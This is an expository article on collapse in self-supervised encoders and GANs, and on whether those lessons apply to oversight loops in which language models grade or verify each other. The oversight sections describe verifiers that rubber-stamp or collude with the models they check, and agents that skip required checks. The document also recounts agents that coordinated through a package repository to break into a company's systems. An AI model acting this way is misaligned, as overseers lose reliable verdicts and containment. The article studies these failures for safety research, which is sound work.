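# Whether the lessons of collapse in representation learning and GANs carry over to the oversight of language models

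## What is collapse, and what is an oversight loop?

In machine learning, collapse is when training produces outputs or representations that have lost the distinctions the task needs. Researchers in two fields encountered it long before language models began to grade each other. Those training image encoders without labels found that a network can get a perfect training score by giving every image the same representation. Others worked on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. They found that the first network may produce only a few kinds of image, or that the two networks may keep adjusting to each other without converging. Both fields have since learned a good deal about what causes these failures and how to prevent them.

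An *oversight loop* is a training or checking arrangement in which models do at least part of the judging of a model's work. For example, one language model may grade another's answers, two may argue in front of a judge, or two agents may review each other's code. These loops degenerate too, and their failures are usually compared to collapse in representation learning and GANs. In an early proposal, *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) named GANs among the successes of competitive training and counted it in debate's favour that advances in such training would carry over to AI alignment. If the advances carry over, the failures may too. A model that is supposed to catch mistakes but starts approving everything may have failed in the same way as an encoder that gives every picture the same description, or it may have learned to cooperate with the model it checks, at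 the overseer's expense.

### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. As it turns an input into an output, it computes a *representation*, a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for the input. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network is doing, and the *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. Training changes the weights in many small steps in the opposite direction, so it optimizes only what the loss measures. This causes trouble if the loss requires only that two distorted copies of one photograph get matching vectors. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) points out that the network can meet this requirement by giving every photograph the same vector, which then carries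 no information about the photograph.

For a language model the usual vocabulary is that of reinforcement learning. The model is a *policy*, written π(y|x): the probability it gives to each response y to a prompt x. The model samples responses, a person or a program or another model assigns each one a *reward* r(x, y), and training makes the well-rewarded responses more likely. Trainers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from a *reference model*, most often a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The quantity to maximise is then

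$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If every response earns the same reward, the best policy is simply the reference model, with all its variety. If β is small and one response earns a little more than the rest, nearly all the probability can end up on that one. The penalty limits how far the policy travels. It does not make a bad reward good.

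### Five oversight loops

In *debate*, two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Training changes the debaters, which are typically two copies of one model. Since human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect a second model, trained to predict the human's verdicts, to judge most debates.

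*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) introduced *prover-verifier training*, which rewards a verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and a stronger prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that answer is correct. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) adapted the idea to language models and grade-school mathematics. Each round trains a small verifier to predict whether a solution is correct, then trains a larger prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct, convincing solutions, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect, convincing ones. The known answers in the dataset determine which solutions are correct. People take part only after training, in a test of whether they can check the solutions more easily when short of time.

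*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes *iterated amplification*, which starts with a question too hard for a human to answer alone. The human splits it into subquestions, gives those to copies of the model and combines the replies. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the next round uses the improved model. There is no external objective, so the standard for a good answer comes entirely from how the human splits the question and combines the replies. To save labour, a second model learns to imitate the human's part and generates the training data.

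*Self-rewarding training* uses one model to both write responses and grade them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B write four responses to each prompt and grade each out of five against a written rubric. They then trained it to prefer its top-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one, using direct preference optimization, a method that learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. The improved model wrote and graded the next batch. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a reward model to human preferences and then freezes it, whereas here the grader changes along with the model it grades. Humans supplied 3,200 example responses and the rankings behind 1,630 grading examples as seed data. Over three iterations, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 20.44%, with GPT-4 as the judge, though mathematics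 and logical reasoning did not improve. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version, in which the reward for a response is the log-probability that the current model assigns to it. The current model is also the reference model, so the point from which training measures drift moves every round.

*Peer verification* does not require training. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents go through ten episodes together. In each episode, both agents do their own task and then accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only after it has received the other's complete work log. The logs are thousands of characters long but the channel carries only about a thousand, so under this rule the agents must always reject. A program then awards points for each verdict that matches whether the work was actually correct,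 and each agent writes a private note that stays in its memory. The agents reject at first but gradually start accepting. Humans wrote the rule and the prompts, but no human judges the work or the verdicts.

### Four explanations for one bad verifier

Suppose a firm trains two language models together. One, the prover, writes programs, and the other, the verifier, approves or rejects them. After a month, the verifier approves every program, even though 30% of them contain a bug.

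It could be a *trivial optimum*, a solution that scores best on the stated objective while doing none of the intended task. The encoder's constant vector was an example. Suppose the firm was short of labels and gave both models one point whenever they agreed on whether a program works. The prover always labels its own programs as working. A verifier that approves everything earns 1.0 points per program, and a careful one that rejects the thirty bad programs earns 0.7. Training therefore produces a verifier that approves everything, and more training won't fix it.

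Collapse could also be a *failure to settle*, in which training never reaches the good equilibrium of a game, although that equilibrium exists. An equilibrium is a state in which no player gains by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose the firm did run tests, rewarded the verifier for matching the results, and rewarded the prover for working programs that the verifier approves, with a smaller reward for broken ones that slip through. A verifier that catches bugs and a prover that writes working code would be stable. But before training reaches that state, the prover gets good, the verifier sees hardly any bugs, and its skill at spotting them fades. The prover then gains from submitting bugs again, until the verifier relearns to spot them. Anyone who inspects the system before the verifier relearns finds that it approves everything. Irving and colleagues worried about this cycle in debate,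 where both agents learn honesty and forget how to point out lies, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Kirchner and colleagues concede that they have no formal guarantee of finding the equilibrium efficiently with neural networks.

A trivial optimum and a failure to converge are both *optimization artifacts*. They result from the objective or the learning dynamics, not from one model reasoning about another.

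*Correlated error* is agreement on wrong answers that comes from shared data, architecture or ability, without any coordination. Perhaps the firm built both models from one pretrained model that never learned how a certain date function behaves in leap years, and all thirty bugs come from that gap. The verifier checks each program properly but misses the bug for the same reason that the prover wrote it. It approves everything this prover gets wrong, but it would reject a program with some other kind of bug.

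The remaining explanation is *strategic collusion*, in which models keep up an arrangement against the overseer's aim because each takes account of what the other will do. Suppose the two models swap roles every week and remember what happened. The verifier can find the bugs, and lists them when asked in private. But each model expects that rejecting the other's work this week would get its own work rejected next week, so it approves. This explanation doesn't require a secret code or malice, but it is wrong if the verifier would approve just as readily whatever it expected its partner to do.

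### Why the cause decides the remedy

The firm can remove the trivial optimum by awarding points based on the test results instead of the prover's opinion. The rubber stamp then scores 0.7 and the careful verifier scores 1.0. A failure to settle calls for a change in the training procedure. Kirchner and colleagues already train each verifier on solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, so that it keeps seeing old tricks. If the two models' errors are correlated, a new loss helps only if it adds the knowledge that both models lack, and a verifier with a different training history may help more.

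Changing the loss might do nothing to stop collusion. Suppose the firm penalizes both models for every approved bug that an audit finds. If the models can predict each other, they could adjust to the penalty and keep approving the bugs that the audit tends to miss.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this worry with 45 pairs of agents in a version of the peer-verification game. The experiment saved each pair's history once mutual approval had formed, then told the agents that rewards had stopped. Both agents still accepted in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Wiping both agents' memories ended the mutual approval in every case. The approval seems to outlast its incentive, but that incentive was only points announced in a prompt. The models were not retrained, so the result is little evidence of what a new training loss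 would do.

Luo and colleagues retrained Qwen3.6-27B, rewarding verdicts for being based on the required log rather than for being correct. On task sequences the model had not trained on, mutual acceptance fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, while its success at its own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. The claim that a new loss cannot reduce collusion is therefore too strong, at least for what these two papers call collusion.

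They both use the word more broadly than the definition above, counting any episode in which the two agents accept without the log. By Luo and colleagues' own analysis, accepting blindly earns an agent more points than rejecting whenever its peer is right more than half the time, and the peer was right in about 87% of episodes. This calculation doesn't depend on the peer's verdict, so an agent could come to accept blindly without considering what its peer would do. Much of this behaviour therefore looks closer to a trivial optimum of the points system than to strategic collusion. Some of it may still be strategic, since Cahyono reports that some pairs began with an explicit agreement in their messages.

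### Three reasons the analogy might fail

One objection to the analogy is that language tasks have meaning. An image encoder usually starts from random weights, and its loss may measure only agreement. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge, and whether a program works does not depend on who grades it. That knowledge may keep a loop from reaching empty solutions. But meaning can affect training only if it affects the reward, and in the firm's pay-for-agreement scheme it never does. Training capable models on agreement alone would test whether their answers still become empty.

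Another difference is that human verdicts can anchor an oversight loop, whereas a plain encoder or GAN has none. An *external anchor* is a signal the trained models cannot change, such as a human verdict, a labelled answer or a program's output. But oversight loops often lack a human too. Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a hand-coded algorithm in their experiments, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that amplification need not always use a human. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the human contribution is seed data from before the first round. An anchor can also reward the wrong behaviour. The points in the peer-verification game always accurately reflect whether the work was correct, but they still reward agents for skipping the check.

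The last objection is that agents may model each other, but this would make oversight loops worse than their predecessors. The two networks of a GAN affect each other through gradients, and neither needs to predict what the other will do next. Language models can read each other's messages, remember past dealings and write down what they expect. Irving and colleagues kept debate zero-sum partly because debaters who were both rewarded for seeming honest could collude on consistent-sounding lies. Models have already coordinated against a check. Luo and colleagues recount how, in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation that were meant to be isolated from one another used a package repository as a message board and together broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Two models that approve each other's work are not necessarily doing something similar. To show collusion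 in the firm's verifier, an investigator would have to change what the verifier expects of its partner, hold the programs and the rewards fixed, and find that the verdicts change.

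## Why do self-supervised representations collapse, and what stops it?

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on unlabelled data. Some methods train it to produce matching vectors, called *embeddings*, for two distorted copies of one photograph, called *views*. One view might be a tight crop and the other a version with shifted colours. These distortions rarely change what the photograph shows, so an encoder that ignores them should represent the photograph's subject. Someone with a small labelled dataset can then freeze the encoder and fit a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to its embeddings.

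If f is the encoder and x₁ and x₂ are two views of one image, the agreement loss is the average squared distance between the embeddings:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|^2$$

A constant output has a loss of exactly zero, the lowest possible, so it is a global minimum. A useful encoder will usually have a slightly higher loss, because it has to tell dogs from cats, and a tight crop of an ear doesn't always show which animal it came from.

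Gradient descent finds the constant output easily. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) shows this with a method called SimSiam. SimSiam sends both views through one encoder and adds a small network, the *predictor*, which tries to turn the first embedding into the second. It also applies a *stop-gradient*, which treats the second embedding as a fixed target when computing gradients. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between prediction and target, so its minimum is −1. When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, the loss soon reached −1. Accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes of photographs, was 0.1%, no better than guessing, compared with 67.7% with the stop-gradient. Both runs had the predictor and the same normalization layers, so these don't prevent collapse by themselves.

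SimSiam simplified BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), which Grill and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. In BYOL the target comes from a second encoder, the *teacher*, whose weights are a slowly updated moving average of the first encoder's weights.

### Complete and dimensional collapse

*Complete collapse* means the encoder gives every image the same embedding. In *dimensional collapse*, the embeddings still differ from image to image, but only along a few of the available directions. For example, if an encoder outputs 64 numbers that are always equal to each other, its embeddings carry no more information than a single number would.

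A check for complete collapse can miss this. Chen and He rescale each embedding to length 1 and measure how much each coordinate varies across images. The standard deviation is zero if the output is constant, and close to 1/√d if the embeddings spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions. But the encoder with 64 equal coordinates can pass too. After rescaling, every coordinate is +1/8 or −1/8. If the images split evenly between the two values, the standard deviation is 1/8, which is exactly 1/√64. The *participation ratio* catches this case. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances of the embeddings along their principal axes, it is

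$$\frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_d^2}$$

This equals d when the variance is the same along every axis, and 1 when a single axis carries all of it.

A remedy for one kind of collapse may not work for the other. Wen and Li (2022), in *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, analysed how a small nonlinear network learns from data with one strong feature and one weak feature. Batch normalization, which rescales each output to a fixed mean and variance across a batch of images, prevents a constant output. But Wen and Li proved that even with batch normalization, a network without a predictor learns only the strong feature in every neuron and ignores the weak one.

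### A model with two weights

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how collapse happens and how a stop-gradient can prevent it. Let each view be a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the two views of one item have correlation r. The encoder multiplies its input by a weight w, and the predictor multiplies the result by a weight p. The loss is

$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(pwx_1-wx_2)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,w^2\,(p^2-2pr+1)$$

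It is zero when w = 0, whatever p is. The encoder then maps every input to zero, which is complete collapse.

Suppose training follows the gradient in very small steps. Without a stop-gradient, w changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-w\,(p^2-2pr+1)$$

The bracket equals (p − r)² + (1 − r²). This is positive whenever the correlation r is less than perfect, so w goes to zero from every starting point. With r = 0.8, the bracket is at least 0.36, so w decays at least as fast as e^(−0.36t). A better predictor reduces the error but can't remove it, and shrinking w always reduces the remaining error.

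A stop-gradient removes the part of the gradient that comes from the target, wx₂. The equations become

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=wp\,(r-p),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=w^2\,(r-p)$$

The best prediction of the target is r times the first embedding. When both weights are positive, training enlarges them if p is below r, because the prediction is too small, and shrinks them if p is above r. Multiplying the first equation by w and the second by p gives the same right-hand side, so w² − p² never changes, and the starting values determine where training ends.

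Suppose r = 0.8 and training starts at w = 1 and p = 0.1, so that w² − p² = 0.99. Training raises p to 0.8, where both rates are zero and w² = 0.99 + 0.64 = 1.63, so w settles near 1.28. The encoder hasn't collapsed, although w = 0 is still a global minimum of the loss. If training starts at w = 0.5 and p = 1 instead, then w² − p² = −0.75. Now p can't reach 0.8, because w² would have to be −0.11. So w goes to zero while p is still about 0.87, and the encoder collapses despite the stop-gradient.

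The model also collapses without its predictor. If p is fixed at 1, the predictor copies its input and the stop-gradient version becomes dw/dt = −w(1 − r), which sends w to zero. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) recounts Chen and He's more general argument that the gradient points the same way with or without the stop-gradient if the predictor is the identity and each view takes a turn as the target.

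### What the theory explains

In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) studied linear encoders and predictors of any size. The two-weight model is the one-dimensional case of their equations. If the data vary equally in all directions and the predictor is symmetric, the encoder's behaviour can separate into independent directions, each of which follows the two-weight equations. Some directions can grow while others shrink to zero, which is dimensional collapse. They saw this pattern when they trained BYOL on STL-10, a small image benchmark.

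Their theory also accounts for settings that engineers had found by trial and error. If the predictor learns α times as fast as the encoder, the quantity that stays constant is w² − p²/α, and fewer starting points lead to collapse. But the encoder's w² then changes only 1/α as much as p², so a very fast predictor leaves the encoder almost untrained. When Tian and colleagues used the best possible linear predictor at every step, accuracy on STL-10 was about 41%, compared with 74–75% when they trained the predictor by gradient descent.

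Weight decay, a routine setting that pulls all weights towards zero, has mixed effects. It shrinks the difference w² − p² towards zero, so whatever the predictor learns, the encoder learns too. But it also makes zero a stable equilibrium. In the two-weight model with r = 0.8 and a decay rate of 0.07, if w and p start at the same value, they settle at 0.7 when that value is above 0.1 and fall to zero when it is below. If the decay rate is above 0.16, the model collapses from every starting point.

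When the encoder is growing fast, a moving-average teacher lags behind it. The predictor's target therefore starts modest and rises as the teacher catches up. Tian and colleagues describe this as an automatic curriculum. When they forced a linear predictor to be symmetric, BYOL reached 75.1% accuracy on STL-10 with the moving average and 36.6% without it.

The theory also led to a method, DirectPred, which computes the predictor from the correlations among the encoder's outputs instead of training it. On ImageNet it reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor. The encoder was a deep nonlinear network, so at least part of the linear theory seems to apply beyond its assumptions.

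Wen and Li object that Tian and colleagues explain the predictor's effect by the state it converges to. They found that a predictor initialized as an identity matrix often returns to one by the end of training, yet a predictor fixed at the identity works much worse. The trained predictor's benefit must therefore arise in the middle of training. In their account, some neurons learn the strong feature first, and the predictor makes that feature available wherever the loss requires it. This reduces the pressure on the remaining neurons to learn the strong feature themselves, so they learn the weak feature faster.

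Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, proved that the stop-gradient and moving-average procedures do not, in general, follow the gradient of the loss or of any other smooth function. The two-weight model shows why. If dw/dt and dp/dt were the slopes of one function, the derivative of the first with respect to p would equal the derivative of the second with respect to w. But these derivatives are w(r − 2p) and 2w(r − p), which differ by wr. The constant output is still a global minimum of the loss, but training no longer moves toward it.

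Ponce and colleagues also proved that if either procedure converges, it generally converges to a solution that hasn't collapsed. But when they trained encoders on video for 300,000 steps, the weights didn't converge under either procedure, so this guarantee didn't apply. Accuracy rose and then fell with the stop-gradient, and rose and then levelled off with the moving average. The guarantee also doesn't cover linear networks, because they can still converge to zero. Plain gradient descent on the original loss always collapses in the linear case, whereas in 10,000 simulated runs with one-dimensional inputs, the moving average avoided collapse 92.8% of the time and the stop-gradient 82.0%.

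Collapse can also set in late, after an encoder has learned something useful. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, trained networks to match each image's embedding to a learned embedding of its class label. On two standard image datasets, accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then declined, even though the loss kept falling. To explain this, they built a model that leaves out the network and moves the embeddings directly. If every sample fits one class, the classes stay apart. But suppose a share φ of the samples are *frustrated*, meaning that they pull towards every class at once. At rest, each class embedding must then satisfy

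$$v_i=(1-\varphi)\,v_i+\varphi\,\bar v$$

where v̄ is the average of all the class embeddings. This holds only if every class embedding equals v̄. Any frustration at all therefore ends in complete collapse, though it may take a long time. Fitting happens at a rate γ and collapse at a rate of about γφ, so with 1% of samples frustrated, collapse takes roughly a hundred times as long as fitting.

Imperfect correlation has a similar effect in the two-weight model. If r is exactly 1, training that starts at w = 1 and p = 0.1 ends near w = 0.44 even without a stop-gradient, because the predictor can remove the error entirely before w reaches zero. In both models, the embeddings shrink because training can't reduce the remaining error any other way. Yao and colleagues saw the same shrinking in a linear classifier that had no frustrated samples but couldn't fit its targets exactly.

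Adding a linear predictor and a stop-gradient to Yao and colleagues' model creates equilibria where the classes stay separate. The linear classifier's accuracy then approached 1 − φ, the highest possible when a fraction φ of the samples have misleading features. Yao and colleagues caution that they left out weight decay and momentum, and that the randomness of ordinary training can still cause a long run to collapse.

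### Writing the wanted spread into the loss

The other family of remedies changes the loss so that a constant output no longer scores best. Contrastive learning does this with *negative pairs*, which are views of different images, and trains the encoder to push their embeddings apart. In a batch of N images, each image i contributes

$$-\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i')}{\tau}+\log\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j')}{\tau}\right)$$

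where z_i and z_i′ are the embeddings of its two views, sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant. With a constant encoder every similarity is 1 and the loss is log N, about 5.5 for 256 images. An encoder that matches the two views of each image and makes different images perpendicular scores about 0.01 when τ = 0.1. The price was large batches, with 4,096 images at a time in one well-known method, SimCLR. Dimensional collapse can still occur as well, as Jing and colleagues found.

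Negative pairs and SimSiam's predictor may prevent collapse in much the same way. In *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) split each embedding into the average over the batch and a remainder specific to the image. They trained an encoder with one random negative per image, then removed each part of the negative in turn. The encoder collapsed when they removed the average, but accuracy rose from 36.2% to 47.4% when they removed the remainder. In this set-up the negative helped by pushing embeddings away from their common centre, and the details of the other image were noise. SimSiam's gradient pushes embeddings away from the centre in a similar way, and also makes their coordinates less correlated. Zhang and colleagues also rejected Chen and He's explanation that the predictor approximates an average over many views, because computing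 that average directly from 10 or 25 views still led to collapse.

The loss can also encourage spread and decorrelation directly. VICReg, by Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, adds two terms to the agreement loss. The variance term counters complete collapse by penalizing any coordinate whose standard deviation across the batch falls below a threshold. The covariance term counters dimensional collapse by penalizing correlation between different coordinates. Barlow Twins, by Zbontar and colleagues, measures the correlation between each coordinate of one view's embedding and each coordinate of the other's. It trains matching coordinates towards a correlation of 1 and all other pairs towards 0.

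In the two-weight model, a variance term prevents collapse without a stop-gradient. With p fixed at 1 and r = 0.8, the agreement loss is 0.2w². Adding a penalty of 1 − w whenever w lies between 0 and 1 makes the total loss fall from 1 at w = 0 to 0.2 at w = 1, so ordinary gradient descent from any positive w ends at w = 1.

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compare designing such safeguards to playing Whac-A-Mole, partly because an encoder can satisfy some of them while its embeddings are still degenerate. Their method, LeJEPA, specifies the whole distribution of the embeddings as an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same variance in every direction. They chose this distribution because nobody knows in advance what task the encoder will serve. If the embeddings vary a lot in one direction and very little in another, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights will struggle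 with a task that depends on the second direction. Balestriero and LeCun prove that for any embeddings with uneven variance, there is some task on which embeddings with the same total variance, spread evenly, give a less biased probe.

LeJEPA enforces the target distribution by projecting the embeddings onto many random directions and comparing each one-dimensional projection with a standard normal distribution. If the projections match in every direction, the full distribution matches the target. LeJEPA uses no stop-gradient or teacher. Balestriero and LeCun tested the method on more than 60 architectures, and a large encoder reached 79% on ImageNet with a linear probe.

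That guarantee assumes unlimited data, and real batches are small. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, searched for batches of 256 embeddings that would pass LeJEPA's test while occupying only some of their 64 dimensions. Every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those confined to 32. Testing more random directions didn't help, because the difficulty is sampling noise. In a batch of 256 confined to 48 dimensions, the embeddings' spread varies across directions only slightly more than it would by chance. With 1,024 embeddings the noise is smaller, and the test rejects the 48-dimensional batches. They built these batches specifically to pass the test, so an encoder might never produce them. But the encoders they trained with LeJEPA also had a participation ratio far below the number of dimensions throughout training.

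They also think the isotropic Gaussian is the wrong target. Views of an ambiguous image tend to disagree, and the agreement term penalizes that disagreement less if the embeddings are short, so it favours short embeddings for ambiguous images. In an isotropic Gaussian, however, an embedding's length is independent of its direction. Their alternative, PolarReg, constrains lengths and angles separately and lets them depend on each other. On ImageNet it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data, and finished 1.8 points higher. This doesn't contradict the proof behind LeJEPA, which concerns the worst case over all tasks, because recognizing everyday objects is presumably not the worst case.

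### Where practice stands

As of 2025, most leading image and video encoders still relied on a stop-gradient or a moving-average teacher. Ponce and colleagues observe that these methods often outperform those that decorrelate features, and that VICReg and Barlow Twins had not yet succeeded at recognizing actions in video. LeJEPA and PolarReg have strengthened the case for putting explicit statistical targets in the loss. But PolarReg's main gains are over LeJEPA and its variants, so they don't establish that such targets now beat the best teacher-based encoders. LeJEPA also still needs tuning. Its one main setting is the weight on its Gaussian term, and Das and Chaudhari report that changing this weight shifted accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet by up to 7.7 points.

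The problem is tractable because researchers can describe a non-collapsed representation without knowing what anyone will use it for. Its embeddings should vary, and in many directions. Researchers can compute both properties from a batch of unlabelled images, watch them during training and add them to the loss. The argument over LeJEPA's target is about which spread is best, and both sides agree on how to recognize a constant output. Spread alone isn't enough, since an encoder that gave every view its own random vector would also have it. The agreement term rules out that encoder without labels, because two views of one photograph usually do show the same thing. The firm's code verifier has no comparable specification. If it approves all of a hundred programs, it may have collapsed or the programs may all work, and the spread of its verdicts is the same in both cases.

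## Why do GANs lose variety or fail to settle?

A GAN learns how varied its outputs should be from real data, so nobody has to specify it. One network, the *generator*, turns random noise z into a sample G(z), such as an image. The other, the *discriminator*, receives a real or generated sample x and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained both networks on one quantity:

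$$\min_G\max_D V=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator learns to raise V by giving real samples high probabilities and generated samples low ones. The generator learns to lower V by producing samples that the discriminator scores as real.

If p_g is the distribution of generated samples, the best discriminator outputs p_data(x)/(p_data(x) + p_g(x)). Putting this back into V gives the generator's score against the best possible opponent:

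$$C(G)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only if they are identical. The lowest possible score is therefore −log 4, about −1.39, which the generator reaches only by matching the data distribution exactly. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every input.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this equilibrium, but their proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its best response at every step and that training adjusts the generator's probabilities directly. Real training adjusts network weights, and in their experiments they updated the discriminator only once per generator update. Neural networks still have no general guarantee of reaching the equilibrium. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that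 alternating gradient steps can cycle, or converge to points that may not be equilibria.

The two ways of missing the equilibrium, losing variety and circling without getting closer, often occur together, but either can happen alone.

### Chasing one mode after another

A *mode* is a cluster of similar samples, such as all the pictures of one breed of dog. In *mode collapse*, the generator turns many different noise inputs into nearly the same output. According to Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may produce many images of the same dog from different angles.

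A small example shows why this happens. Suppose half the real images show cats and half show dogs, and the generator draws both perfectly. It only has to choose the share q of cats. Against a fixed discriminator, the part of V that depends on the generator is

$$q\log(1-D(\text{cat}))+(1-q)\log(1-D(\text{dog}))$$

This is a straight line in q, so unless the two animals get exactly the same score, the generator's best choice is all cats or all dogs. Suppose cats score slightly higher and the generator switches to making only cats. The best discriminator then gives cats 1/3 and dogs 1, because every dog it receives is real. The generator now does best by making only dogs, and the cycle repeats with the animals swapped.

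Goodfellow attributes the loss of variety to the order of the minimum and the maximum. In the minimax problem, the generator is fixed first and the discriminator is then optimised against it. An all-cat generator scores −0.95 and an even mix scores −1.39, so the even mix is better for the generator. In the maximin problem, the discriminator is fixed first. Even if it outputs 1/2 for both animals, an all-cat generator scores the same as an even mix, so nothing favours variety. Gradient training updates both networks together and doesn't impose either order, but Goodfellow suggests that it often behaves like the maximin problem. He doubts that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the cause, since GANs that approximate other divergences also collapse.

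In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) describe each ordinary generator update as a partial collapse towards the point the discriminator currently rates highest. When they trained a standard GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a ring, the generator moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time.

### Circling the equilibrium

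The other failure occurs even in a game with two numbers. One player controls x and tries to make the product xy small, and the other controls y and tries to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take a gradient step of size h at the same time, the new values are

$$x'=x-hy,\qquad y'=y+hx$$

Squaring and adding these gives

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+h^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

So each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, the players go round the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and after 100 steps they are 1.64 times as far from it as at the start. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but never reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players follow a circle. If they take turns instead of moving at the same time, they stay in a bounded loop but still don't approach the equilibrium.

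*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reproduces the same problem in a tiny GAN called the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at 0, and the generator puts all its samples at a point θ. The discriminator has one parameter, ψ, and gives a sample at x the score ψx, where a higher score means the sample looks more fake. Near the equilibrium, θ = ψ = 0, this game behaves like the product game with the step size scaled by a constant.

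Suppose θ starts to the right of the data. The discriminator learns a positive slope, which pushes the generator left. The slope keeps growing until the generator reaches 0, so it is steepest when the generator matches the data. The generator overshoots, and the same thing happens in reverse on the other side. Even if the generator starts at 0, nothing pushes the discriminator's slope towards zero.

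The real data in this example are a single point, so there is no variety to lose. The circling therefore needs a separate explanation from mode collapse.

Whether realistic GANs behave like this depends partly on the data. Earlier work had proved that ordinary GAN training converges near the equilibrium if the real and generated distributions both spread through the whole space. Images probably don't, because most random grids of pixels look like static and photographs occupy something more like a thin surface. Mescheder and colleagues point out that the discriminator can keep a slope leading off that surface without being penalized, and this slope pushes a correct generator away from the data.

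### Turning the spiral inward

A *gradient penalty* adds a cost for steepness. In the product game, this means subtracting (γ/2)y² from the second player's payoff, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. That player's update becomes

$$y'=y+h(x-\gamma y)$$

For γ below 2, the distance now changes by an average factor of √(1 − hγ + h²) per step, so the spiral turns inward whenever γ is larger than h. With h = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the factor is about 0.98, and after 100 steps the distance falls to roughly 13% of its starting value. At γ = 2 the circling stops. A much stronger penalty makes convergence slow again, because it holds y so close to zero that the first player has little to respond to.

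For a real discriminator, the penalty is the average squared gradient of its score with respect to the input image. Mescheder and colleagues call it R₁ when the average is over real images and R₂ when it is over generated ones. They proved that either version makes training converge if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, the steps are small enough and the generator can match the data. The proof doesn't cover early training, when the networks are far from equilibrium.

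In their experiments on two-dimensional toy data, the penalties were only slightly better than no penalty. But on all thousand classes of ImageNet and on celebrity faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, training without a penalty soon led to mode collapse, while training with R₁ was stable. So instability may be one cause of lost variety in large networks, even though the two are separate in the toy examples.

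### What the other remedies change

*Unrolling* targets mode collapse. Before each generator update, the computer simulates several discriminator updates and differentiates through them, so that the generator's gradient accounts for how the discriminator is likely to change. In the cat-and-dog example, the gradient no longer favors switching to all cats, because the simulated discriminator has already lowered its score for cats. Unrolling differs from actually running extra discriminator updates, because the generator's gradient would then still treat the resulting discriminator as fixed.

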